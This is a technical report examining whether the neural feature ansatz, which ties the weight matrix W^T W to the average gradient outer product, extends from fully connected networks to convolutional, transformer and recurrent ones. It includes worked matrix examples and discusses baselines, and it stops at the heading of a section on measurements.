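# Do the feature-learning regularities of fully connected networks hold in convolutional, transformer and recurrent networks?

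## The regularity found in fully connected networks

A neural network computes its prediction in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of adjustable weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training by gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on a set of examples. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pair of input and output numbers, and it uses its weight matrix once per example. For an input vector $h$ with $d$ entries, a layer with $k$ units computes $\phi(Wh)$, where $W$ is a $k \times d$ matrix and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function.

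A feature is a direction or pattern in a layer's input that the trained network amplifies because it helps predict the target. For example, if a network sorts portraits by whether the sitter wears glasses, we would expect its first layer to amplify pixels around the eyes and damp the background. A candidate rule for fully connected networks is that they tend to amplify the directions in which a small change to the layer's input changes the network's output most. Networks for images, text and other sequences are usually built differently, which makes the rule harder to state for them.

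### Lazy training and feature learning

A network can fit its training data without learning features. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) describes how a nonlinear model behaves like a linear one when its scale is large. A tiny change in the weights is then enough to fit the data, and the output is nearly a linear function of the weights over such a small change. In this lazy regime, the internal features stay roughly as they were at random initialization. In the feature-learning regime, which many papers call "rich", they change substantially during training.

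*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) distinguishes lazy training from feature learning by the network's tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between two examples computed from the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. The kernel stays fixed in lazy training and changes in feature learning. Small initial weights generally favour feature learning, but *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) notes that a network with small initial weights can still train lazily if the weights of one layer are much larger than those of another. The two labels are also coarse, and *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that feature learning has more varieties than they can describe. This report uses the labels only to identify where a rule about learned features can hold, which is only where training has moved the weights.

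### Three matrices

The neural feature matrix of a layer is

$$F = W^\top W .$$

For any unit vector $v$, the quantity $v^\top F v = \|Wv\|^2$ is the squared size of the layer's response to a unit step along $v$. The eigenvectors of $F$ with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the directions that the weights amplify most.

The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, comes from the whole network's behaviour. Take the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the layer's input, multiply it by its own transpose, and average over the $n$ training examples:

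$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_h f(x_i)\,\nabla_h f(x_i)^\top .$$

In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) interpret the top eigenvectors of $G$ as the directions in which perturbing the data has the largest effect on the output. This is because $v^\top G v$ is the squared slope of the output along $v$, averaged over the data. For a network with several outputs, $G$ is the sum of the matrices for the separate outputs.

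The expected gradient outer product, or EGOP, is the same matrix for the true target function $f^*$, averaged over the distribution $\mu$ from which the data come:

$$\mathrm{EGOP} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\left[\nabla f^*(x)\,\nabla f^*(x)^\top\right].$$

The EGOP depends only on the task. A network that has learned the task well should have a first-layer AGOP close to the EGOP.

Suppose the input has three entries and the target is $f^*(x) = 4x_1$. The gradient is $(4, 0, 0)$ everywhere, so

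$$\mathrm{EGOP} = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now take a two-layer network without a nonlinearity, $f(x) = a^\top W x$, with three hidden units. Here are two settings of its weights that compute the target exactly:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\ a = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\\0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{or}\qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\ a = \begin{pmatrix}4\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

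Because both settings give the same function, both have the same AGOP, and it equals the EGOP. Their neural feature matrices differ:

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{or}\qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the identity matrix in the first layer, all three inputs pass through at equal strength and the output weights discard two of them, as if training had left the first layer at its starting value. With the other setting, the first layer selects $x_1$. A perfect fit to the target therefore does not determine which inputs the first layer amplifies, and any rule that ties $W^\top W$ to the AGOP is a claim about where in the network training puts the selection.

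The outer product matters when the target is nonlinear. For $f^*(x) = x_1^2$ with standard normal inputs, the gradient $(2x_1, 0, 0)$ averages to zero because positive and negative slopes cancel. The top-left entry of its outer product, $4x_1^2$, averages to 4.

### The neural feature ansatz

The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that after training

$$W^\top W \propto G^{\alpha}$$

for some power $\alpha > 0$, where $G$ is the AGOP taken at that layer's input. Raising $G$ to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. Many experiments use $\alpha = 1/2$, though for some networks theory gives a value that depends on depth. The selective network above obeys the ansatz with $\alpha = 1/2$ exactly, since the square root of 16 is 4. The network with the identity in its first layer violates it for every $\alpha$.

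Real networks obey it approximately at best, so researchers report a feature correlation between the two matrices. Cosine similarity treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists:

$$\cos(F, G) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(F^\top G)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(F^\top F)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G^\top G)}} .$$

For matrices of this kind, cosine similarity lies between 0 and 1. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting the mean from each list of matrix entries, and it can be negative. Neither measure depends on the overall scale of the matrices. In the example, the selective network scores 1 on both measures, and the unselective one scores 0.58 on cosine similarity and 0.50 on Pearson correlation.

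A high score is weaker evidence than it looks. Tansley and colleagues give a small counterexample with ReLU units: the target is $\max(x_1,0) + \max(x_2,0)$, and the data fall equally often in each quadrant of the plane. A network with two hidden units and no biases can represent this target in essentially one way, with

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G \approx \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

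No power of $G$ is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails. Yet these two matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.89 and a Pearson correlation of exactly 1, because adding a constant to every entry of a matrix doesn't change its Pearson correlation with another.

The two matrices also share a factor. The layer's input affects the network's output only through $W$, so the chain rule gives $G = W^\top K W$, where $K$ is the average gradient outer product with respect to $Wh$, the layer's output before the nonlinearity. This shared factor alone makes $W^\top W$ and $W^\top K W$ somewhat similar. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) measured how similar on a task whose target, $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + x_4x_5 + x_5x_1$, depends on only five input coordinates, so that the EGOP is zero outside a five-by-five block. In a trained fully connected network,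 the neural feature matrix and the AGOP both showed that block, and their cosine similarity was 0.93. Replacing $K$ with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors lowered the similarity to 0.53 and blurred the block. On this task, then, only the increase from about 0.5 to 0.93 needs further explanation. Most published correlations are reported without such a baseline.

### The evidence of 2022

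Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Parthe Pandit and Mikhail Belkin proposed the ansatz in 2022, for fully connected networks only. Their main measurements used ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 64 units. Five of the tasks were yes-or-no questions about celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset (smiling, glasses, rosy cheeks, five o'clock shadow, necktie), and a sixth was digit recognition on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They subtracted the initial weights from the final ones before computing $W^\top W$, so the figures compare the change in the weights during training with the AGOP. In the published table, they label these figures "correlation" without saying which kind.

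| Layer | Five CelebA tasks (lowest to highest) | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 to 0.998 | 0.952 |
| 2 | 0.920 to 0.992 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.694 to 0.943 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 0.732 to 0.972 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.817 to 0.993 | 0.595 |

The control was the correlation between the neural feature matrix at initialization and the one after training. In the first layer, this correlation was less than 0.001 on the face tasks and about 0.01 on SVHN, so the random starting weights do not account for the match. In the deeper layers, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.43.

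First-layer correlations were above 0.97 on every face task, but the set-up favoured high correlations. The first-layer weights started with a standard deviation of one millionth, which pushes that layer hard towards feature learning. A broader test on 121 tabular datasets used the default initialization of the PyTorch software library and four activation functions other than the plain ReLU. The correlations there were lower, with a median above 0.65 in every layer. In two further sweeps on the same datasets, widening the networks from 64 to 1,024 units lowered the correlation, and shrinking the initial weights raised it. Very wide networks drift towards lazy training under common initialization schemes, so both trends fit the view that the regularity depends on feature learning and weakens as training becomes lazy.

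The regularity also had some theoretical support. The simplest case is a network of the form $f(x) = g(Wx)$ that learns from a single example $x$, with $W$ starting at zero and the later layers fixed. Every gradient step adds a matrix whose rows are multiples of $x^\top$, so the rows of $W$ remain multiples of $x^\top$ and $W^\top W$ is proportional to $xx^\top$. The gradient of $f$ at any point is $W^\top$ times a vector, which is a multiple of $x$, so its outer product is also proportional to $xx^\top$. This argument no longer works with many examples and several steps, and the general results needed stronger assumptions. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) still describes the ansatz as an educated guess with good empirical support but no derivation from first principles.

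*Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, the version published in *Science* in 2024, broadens the claim, reporting that the AGOP captures the features of transformers, convolutional networks and recurrent networks as well as fully connected ones.

### Recursive feature machines

One can compute an AGOP for any differentiable predictor, including predictors that have no layers and no weights to inspect. The 2022 work used this to build a learning algorithm, the recursive feature machine (RFM), on top of a kernel machine. A kernel machine predicts the label of a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and an ordinary one fixes its notion of similarity in advance. An RFM adjusts it through a matrix $M$, which begins as the identity. In the notation of Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, each round has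 three steps:

1. Fit the kernel machine to the training data with the current $M$, by solving $\alpha = k(X,X;M)^{-1}y$. The predictor is $f(x) = k(x,X;M)\,\alpha$. (This $\alpha$ is a list of weights on training examples, unrelated to the exponent in the ansatz.)
2. Compute the AGOP $G$ of that predictor over the training data.
3. Set $M = G^{s}$ for a chosen power $s$ and return to step 1. This amounts to multiplying every input by $G^{s/2}$ before measuring similarity, which stretches the directions that mattered to the last fit and shrinks the rest.

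A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x';M) = \exp\left(-(x-x')^\top M (x-x')/L\right)$, where $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Mallinar and colleagues use $s = 1/2$, while the original algorithm used $G$ itself. Step 2 relies on the fitted predictor having informative gradients. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that it does for multi-index models, in which the target depends on the input only through a few directions, by showing that the AGOP recovers those directions.

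The RFM explicitly applies the rule proposed in the ansatz, so if that rule describes what networks do, the RFM and a trained network should learn similar features. Across 12 tasks on CelebA face images, the top eigenvectors of the RFM's matrix and of a trained network's first-layer neural feature matrix had Pearson correlations of at least 0.995. A second comparison used photographs of aeroplanes and trucks, with a small yellow star added to the corner of every truck image. After a fully connected network had fitted the training data almost perfectly, its test accuracy rose from 80% to 99.4% as its feature matrix came to concentrate on the star. The RFM's test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% in the same way.

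The algorithm also predicts well. On the 121 tabular datasets it averaged 85.4% accuracy, against 83.8% for the same kind of kernel without feature learning and 79.4% for neural networks. Boix-Adsera and colleagues reran the procedure on 120 of the datasets and got 85.1% against 83.7%. These results show that the AGOP is useful for prediction, but not that gradient descent computes anything like it. The basic RFM learns features of the raw input only, so it can be compared with a network's first layer but provides little evidence about the deeper ones, where the correlations in the table are weaker.

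### Layers that reuse their weights

The argument so far assumes that a weight matrix is applied to one input vector per example. Many layers instead use weight sharing, applying one matrix at many positions, such as image patches, text tokens or time steps. Even the single-example argument then fails. One gradient step on one example adds to $W$ a sum of terms $\delta_p h_p^\top$, where $h_p$ is the input and $\delta_p$ the error signal at position $p$. The rows of $W$ are then mixtures of many vectors, and the argument does not guarantee that $W^\top W$ and the AGOP mix them in the same proportions.

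A convolutional layer slides a small window over an image. With a 3-by-3 window and three colour channels, each patch is a vector of 27 numbers, and on a 32-by-32 image the layer multiplies about a thousand overlapping patches by the same $W$. The neural feature matrix is therefore 27 by 27, while the original AGOP, which uses the gradient with respect to the whole image, is 3,072 by 3,072. To compare them, one has to take gradients with respect to patches and combine them, even though an edge that matters in one corner of the image may be irrelevant in another. The training regime may also differ. According to *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), fully connected networks tend to do better on image tasks when they train lazily, whereas convolutional networks generally do better with feature learning. Agreement with the ansatz could therefore be stronger in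 convolutional networks than in the fully connected networks that inspired it.

A transformer's attention layers work on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to calculate how much weight each token gives to every other, then mixes the values using those weights. The same three matrices are used at every position, so Beaglehole and colleagues average over token positions, as they average over patches for convolutions. But all three matrices multiply the same token vector, so the full gradient with respect to that vector gives a single AGOP for three different neural feature matrices. These cannot all be proportional to the same power of the AGOP unless they are proportional to one another. A token's vector also affects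 the output through other tokens, which use its key and value.

In a recurrent layer the positions are moments in time. The layer keeps a hidden state, a running summary of the sequence, and updates it with a rule such as $h_t = \phi(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t)$, where $x_t$ is the new input and $W$ and $U$ are the same at every step. $W$ therefore multiplies a hidden state that it helped produce at the previous step. The gradient of the final output with respect to an early hidden state passes back through $W$ once for every later step, so the AGOP at that state contains many copies of $W$, the matrix whose features it is supposed to explain. The last few steps dominate an average over time if repeated multiplication by $W$ shrinks gradients, and the earliest steps dominate if it enlarges them.

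## Which input the gradients are taken with respect to

The AGOP of a whole image is larger than a convolutional filter's $W^\top W$, and the gap grows with the size of the image. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, the whole-image AGOP has about 23 billion entries, while the $W^\top W$ of a 3-by-3 filter applied to it has 729.

The two matrices also describe different things. The whole-image AGOP depends on location, so if the output is sensitive to the bottom-left corner, the entries for those pixels are large. A filter has no location because the layer applies it everywhere, so testing the neural feature ansatz in a convolutional layer requires gradients with respect to patches. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) uses the whole-image matrix to explain which pixels drive a classifier's decisions, a task that depends on location. It keeps only the diagonal, which takes about 600 kilobytes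 at this image size.

### Summing over positions

Suppose a layer applies $W$ to $m$ input vectors $h_1, \dots, h_m$, each with $d$ entries. The network's output then has the form

$$f(x) = g(Wh_1, Wh_2, \dots, Wh_m),$$

where $g$ stands for everything that happens after the multiplication. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, write convolutional networks this way, with patches as the $h_p$, because $g$ can then include pooling, normalization and any number of later layers. Their AGOP adds up the gradient outer products over positions:

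$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{p=1}^{m} \nabla_{h_p} f(x_i)\,\nabla_{h_p} f(x_i)^\top .$$

This matrix is $d$ by $d$, like $W^\top W$. The same formula works for tokens and time steps. If every example has the same number of positions, averaging over positions instead of summing changes only the overall scale. When sequences vary in length, a sum gives long sequences more weight than an average does.

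The gradient with respect to a patch is not the piece of the image gradient that lies under the patch, because patches overlap and one pixel belongs to several of them. Take a row of three pixels and a two-pixel filter $(1,-1)$, which responds to edges, and let the network add up the filter's two responses: $f = (x_1 - x_2) + (x_2 - x_3)$. (This and the other small worked examples in this section are this report's own calculations.) The gradient with respect to each patch is $(1,-1)$, so

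$$G = 2\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 2\,W^\top W .$$

The gradient with respect to the image is $(1, 0, -1)$, because the middle pixel's two contributions cancel. Cutting that gradient into patches gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, whose outer products add up to the identity matrix, which retains no trace of the edge detector. One therefore has to copy the image into separate patches and differentiate with respect to each copy while holding the others fixed.

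Summing over positions throws information away. The gradient with respect to all $m$ inputs at once is a vector with $md$ entries, and its outer product consists of $m^2$ blocks of the form $\nabla_{h_p} f\,\nabla_{h_q} f^\top$. The sum keeps the $m$ blocks with $p = q$ and drops the rest. The dropped blocks, or cross terms, describe how the output's sensitivity at one position goes with its sensitivity at another. Compare two networks that each have a single filter $w$:

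$$f = w^\top h_1 + w^\top h_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f = w^\top h_1 - w^\top h_2 .$$

One function measures the total amount of the pattern $w$ at the two positions, and the other measures the difference between the amounts at each. Both have $G = 2ww^\top$. They differ only in their cross terms, which are $ww^\top$ for the total and $-ww^\top$ for the difference.

Losing the cross terms is reasonable for a comparison with $W^\top W$, since both networks have $W^\top W = ww^\top$ too. Summing the gradients over positions before taking the outer product would keep the cross terms, but it would give the network that computes a difference an AGOP of zero despite its nonzero filter. Because the cross terms are lost, however, agreement with the ansatz is evidence only about what a layer picks out at each position, not about how the network combines positions, which is much of what attention and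 recurrence are for.

Training doesn't drop the cross terms, because each gradient step adds up contributions from all positions, as *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (2020) sets out for convolutions. Starting from $W = 0$, one step on one example makes $W$ proportional to $\sum_p \delta_p h_p^\top$, where $\delta_p$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $Wh_p$, and so

$$W^\top W \propto \sum_{p=1}^{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m} (\delta_p^\top\delta_q)\, h_p h_q^\top .$$

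The terms with $p \neq q$ vanish in general only if the output gradients at different positions are perpendicular. A fully connected network has similar cross terms between different examples, and weight sharing adds cross terms between positions within a single example.

### What counts as the input in each architecture

| Weight matrix | Its input $h_p$ | Position | Other users of the same input |
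|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional filters | Image patch, or patch of the previous layer's output | Place in the image | The skip connection, in residual networks |
| Token embedding | One-hot token | Place in the text | Usually none |
| Query, key or value | Normalized token vector | Place in the text | The other two matrices |
| Recurrent, $U$ | Current input $x_t$ | Time step | Gates, in gated networks |
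| Recurrent, $W$ | Previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ | Time step | Gates, and any output computed at that step |

Gradients in a transformer can be taken with respect to three vectors. The first is each token's one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary item and is zero except for a 1 at the token present. The second is the embedding, a shorter vector that the embedding matrix produces from the one-hot vector and to which every later layer adds its output. The third is the normalized input to each attention layer, which most current transformers compute by rescaling the running sum to a standard size and then multiplying each entry by a learned gain. The query, key and value matrices multiply this normalized vector, so gradients with respect to it are the ones to compare with their $W^\top W$.

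An AGOP with respect to one-hot tokens corresponds to the embedding matrix instead. It is easy to interpret because its rows and columns correspond to vocabulary items, but its gradients describe changes toward fractional tokens, which no text contains. For a network that learns modular addition (adding whole numbers and keeping the remainder), the AGOP in one-hot coordinates is a different matrix from the AGOP in embedding coordinates.

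The running vector has the same number of entries before and after normalization, so the matrix sizes don't show which version the gradients were taken with respect to. But normalization cancels any change in the vector's overall length and rescales each token's vector by a different amount, so no single matrix converts one AGOP into the other.

In a recurrent layer with the update $h_t = \phi(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t)$, the gradient for $U$ is taken with respect to the current input $x_t$, and the gradient for $W$ with respect to the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$. An early hidden state affects the final output only through later states, so if those are held fixed, the gradient is zero at every step but the last. The gradient for $W$ therefore has to include changes in all later states, whereas the gradient for a patch is computed with the other patches fixed. Some implementations concatenate $h_{t-1}$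 and $x_t$ and multiply the result by a single matrix $[W\ U]$. The neural feature matrix of this combined matrix has extra blocks, $W^\top U$ and its transpose, and the feature correlation then depends partly on the relative scale of the hidden states and the inputs.

The AGOP also depends on which output is differentiated. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) defines it through the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients of all outputs. A language model has tens of thousands of outputs at every position, so a full Jacobian takes a lot of computation. The gradient of the loss takes less, because the loss is a single number, but it gives a different matrix. With one output and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$, the loss gradient is $(f-y)\nabla_h f$, so the average weights each example by its squared error, and an example that the network fits perfectly contributes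 nothing. Boix-Adsera and colleagues include a loss-gradient variant, the "equivariant" neural feature ansatz, among the relations they compare.

### Several paths from one input

The same token vector feeds the query, key and value matrices, so it affects the output along several paths. Boix-Adsera and colleagues give a general way to isolate one path. They write the network as $f(x) = g(Wh(x), x)$, where the second argument covers every path from $x$ to the output that does not pass through this $W$, and they differentiate only through the first argument. The result is $W^\top\delta$, where $\delta$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $Wh$.

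The total gradient with respect to the token vector is instead

$$\nabla_h f = W_Q^\top \delta_Q + W_K^\top \delta_K + W_V^\top \delta_V ,$$

where $\delta_Q$, $\delta_K$ and $\delta_V$ are the gradients of the output at the query, key and value. Its outer product has nine terms. Three involve a single matrix and six mix two of them. Suppose the token vector has two entries, the query matrix reads only the first, the value matrix reads only the second, the key path contributes nothing, and the output has slope 1 along each of the active paths. Then

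$$W_Q^\top W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{total}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the gradient is taken through the query matrix alone and 0.5 with the total gradient. Both values are correct, but they measure different things. The three matrices can satisfy the ansatz separately only with the single-path gradient.

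A residual connection widens the gap. In a residual network, a block's input goes into a convolution and also skips past it unchanged, so the total gradient includes a term that involves none of the block's weight matrices. This term can point in any direction, including directions that the convolution ignores. The same happens in a transformer if one takes the gradient with respect to the residual stream before normalization. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole and colleagues report separate correlations for queries, keys and values. They build the AGOP from gradients with respect to each matrix's output, which amounts to following one path at a time.

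### The units of the input matter

Even with the right vector and the right path, the feature correlation depends on the coordinates used for the input. Let $h = Eu$, where $u$ is another description of the same input and $E$ is a fixed matrix. The layer computes $Wh = (WE)u$, so its neural feature matrix in the new coordinates is $(WE)^\top WE = E^\top F E$. By the chain rule, $\nabla_u f = E^\top \nabla_h f$, so the AGOP becomes $E^\top G E$. Although both matrices change in the same way, their similarity can change substantially.

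Suppose a layer amplifies its first input coordinate ten times as strongly as its second, and the network's output is equally sensitive to both. In the original coordinates, $F = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$ and $G = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$, where $\mathrm{diag}(a, b)$ is the matrix with $a$ and $b$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| $E$ | $E^\top F E$ | $E^\top G E$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
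| No change | $\mathrm{diag}(1,\ 0.01)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(1,\ 1)$ | 0.71 |
| $\mathrm{diag}(10,\ 1)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(100,\ 0.01)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(100,\ 1)$ | 1.00 |
| $\mathrm{diag}(1,\ \sqrt{10})$ | $\mathrm{diag}(1,\ 0.1)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(1,\ 10)$ | 0.20 |

These three descriptions are of the same network, and its predictions are the same in each. Measuring the first coordinate in units ten times as large makes it dominate both matrices, so the difference between them in the second coordinate barely affects the score. Measuring the second coordinate in larger units makes that difference affect the score more.

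Exact proportionality is safe from this. If $F = cG$, then $E^\top F E = c\,E^\top G E$ for every $E$. A relation with an exponent other than 1 is not safe, because $E^\top G^\alpha E$ and $(E^\top G E)^\alpha$ are different matrices in general. Let $G = \mathrm{diag}(1, 16, 16)$ and $F = \mathrm{diag}(1, 4, 4)$, so that $F = G^{1/2}$ exactly. With $E = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2, 1)$ the matrices become

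$$E^\top F E = \mathrm{diag}(1, 16, 4), \qquad E^\top G E = \mathrm{diag}(1, 64, 16).$$

The second entries now require an exponent of 2/3 and the third still require 1/2, so no single exponent fits. An exact relation with exponent 1/2 can therefore hold in one set of units and fail in another, which complicates comparisons across architectures. The convolutional ansatz of Beaglehole and colleagues has exponent 1, while Mallinar and colleagues use 1/2 for their one-hidden-layer networks.

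Rotating the axes does not affect cosine similarity or relations with an exponent, but it can change the Pearson correlation, which subtracts the average matrix entry, because that average depends on the axes. In the earlier ReLU counterexample, rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves $F$, the identity matrix, unchanged and turns $G$ into $\mathrm{diag}(0.75, 0.25)$. The cosine similarity stays at 0.89, but the Pearson correlation drops from 1 to 0.82. The axes are meaningful for pixels but much less so for the entries of an embedding, which is a reason to prefer cosine similarity in transformers.

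Changes of units like these are routine. Switching between measuring before and after a transformer's learned gain is one, with $E = \mathrm{diag}(\text{gains})$. Going from embeddings to one-hot tokens is another, with $E$ the embedding matrix. *Feature learning as alignment* rescales every pixel of the SVHN house numbers to the same standard deviation but scales the CelebA faces to lie between 0 and 1. Rescaling changes correlations only when the factor differs from pixel to pixel.

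The usual convention is to take gradients with respect to the vector that the weights multiply, as *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) does in the original ansatz. A good reason for this is that gradient descent changes $W$ by multiples of $\delta_p h_p^\top$, where $h_p$ is that vector, and would take a different path if the data were in other units. If training causes the regularity, the coordinates used in training are the natural place to look for it.

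Even with this convention, different query and key matrices can give the same attention scores. The score between two tokens is $(W_Q h_p)^\top (W_K h_q)$, and for any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ with $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(A^{-1})^\top W_K$ leaves every score the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses this invariance, and a similar one between the value and output matrices, to match up the attention heads of separately trained models. The replacement changes only one side of the ansatz, because the gradient through the query path stays the same while $W_Q^\top W_Q$ becomes $W_Q^\top A^\top A W_Q$. If $W_Q$ and $G_Q$ are both the 2-by-2 identity, choosing $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$ lowers the cosine similarity between the two sides from 1 to 0.71 without changing any predictions. Since the function the model computes doesn't determine $W_Q^\top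 W_Q$, the ansatz can hold for queries and keys only because of initialization and training.

### The factor that both matrices contain

The factorization $G = W^\top K W$ carries over to layers with shared weights, provided that the gradients follow one path. The gradient at each position is then $W^\top\delta_p$, and $K$ becomes a sum over positions:

$$K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{p=1}^{m} \delta_p(x_i)\,\delta_p(x_i)^\top .$$

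When $K$ is a multiple of the identity, $F$ and $G$ are exactly proportional even if the network has learned nothing, because they share the factor $W$.

How much the shared factor contributes depends on how evenly $K$ spreads over the layer's units. Suppose the $k$ rows of $W$ are perpendicular and of unit length. The cosine similarity then works out as

$$\cos(F, G) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K)}{\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)}} .$$

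With 16 units, the score is 0.25 if the output depends on a single combination of them and 1 if $K$ weights all 16 equally. The eigenvectors of $K$ don't enter the formula, so a score anywhere in that range would not reflect alignment between $K$ and the weights. In a layer with weight sharing, $K$ adds up contributions from many positions per example. This may well spread $K$ more evenly, which would raise the score for reasons unrelated to features.

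The control with randomized eigenvectors of $K$ measures the shared factor's contribution. It lowered the similarity from 0.93 to 0.53 on a five-coordinate task. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala call this the chain-monomial task because its target multiplies neighbours on a ring of coordinates. In the five-by-five block for these coordinates, the EGOP's entries are 2 on the diagonal, 1 for coordinates two steps apart on the ring and 0 for neighbours. The network had 32 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, small initial weights in the first layer and 384 training examples.

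In that network, the standard deviation of $K$'s eigenvalues was 5.9 times their average, so $K$ was far from a multiple of the identity and the trivial explanation for a high score does not apply. A repeat of the control on CelebA photographs, with the task of detecting glasses, compared only the diagonals of the two matrices, by Pearson correlation. Randomizing the eigenvectors lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.04, compared with a randomized baseline of 0.53 in the first control. Since the task and the measure both changed, neither baseline can serve as a standard correction, and every architecture, layer and measure needs its own.

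### Separating what training changed

A trained weight matrix is the sum of its initial value $W_0$ and the change $\bar W = W - W_0$. With large initial weights, $W_0$ can dominate $W^\top W$ even after the network has learned a good deal. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore define a centred feature correlation, which puts the change in place of the weights on both sides:

$$\rho_{\text{centred}} = \cos\left(\bar W^\top \bar W,\ \bar W^\top K \bar W\right).$$

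$K$ still comes from the full network at the time of measurement. When the change in the weights is much larger than the initial weights, the centred and ordinary correlations are nearly equal. The 2022 figures for fully connected networks are correlations between the change in the weights and the ordinary AGOP, so they are not strictly comparable with either the centred or the ordinary correlations.

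Centring isolates the alignment that weight updates produce, but it does not measure how much this alignment affects the network. In lazy training, the change in the weights, $\bar W$, is tiny compared with the initial weights, $W_0$, yet its centred correlation can still be close to 1. A centred value should therefore be reported with the relative size of the change, $\|\bar W\|/\|W\|$. Centring also requires the initial weights, which are often not released with published models.

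A single correlation from a convolutional, transformer or recurrent layer is hard to interpret with all this in play, even one above 0.9, which is the usual range that Beaglehole and colleagues report for pretrained image networks. A fair comparison between architectures needs the same input, path, units, exponent and similarity measure throughout, and these baselines:

- The same correlation in the untrained network. Beaglehole and colleagues made this check for their convolutional networks and found lower correlations at initialization. Experience with another tool shows why it is worth the trouble. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as combinations of a few patterns, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that common scores for their quality were often similar on trained and randomly initialized transformers.
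- The correlation between $W_0^\top W_0$ and the final $W^\top W$, which shows how much of the learned matrix was there at the start.
- The correlation after randomizing the eigenvectors of $K$, layer by layer.
- The centred correlation, together with the relative size of the weight change.

A single number also combines two kinds of agreement. *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an exact functional relation between the AGOP and $W^\top W$ is a stronger condition than compatible eigenspaces (roughly, that the two matrices single out the same directions). The matrices $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$ from the units example can share a full set of eigenvectors, yet no nonzero power of one is proportional to the other.

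*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) studied networks that learned from a teacher network whose output depends on a few input directions. It measured directions separately from how much of the AGOP and the weights lay along them. The top eigenvectors of the AGOP lay close to the teacher's directions, with an average squared cosine of 0.85 to 0.96, and those directions accounted for 83% to 90% of the AGOP's total eigenvalue. The same directions accounted for only 29% to 50% of the squared norm of the weights. The two shares would be equal if the weight matrix's outer product were proportional to the AGOP, so exponent 1 clearly fails here.

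The paper does not test the square root, and the gap is not enough to rule it out. Taking the square root makes the eigenvalues more equal, so the many minor directions hold a larger share of the total. For example, in a hypothetical 100-dimensional input, ten directions might share 85% of the AGOP's total equally, with the other ninety sharing the rest equally. Those ten directions would hold only 44% of the total for the square root of the AGOP, which is well inside the range measured for the weights.

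## Measurements on trained convolutional, transformer and recurrent networks

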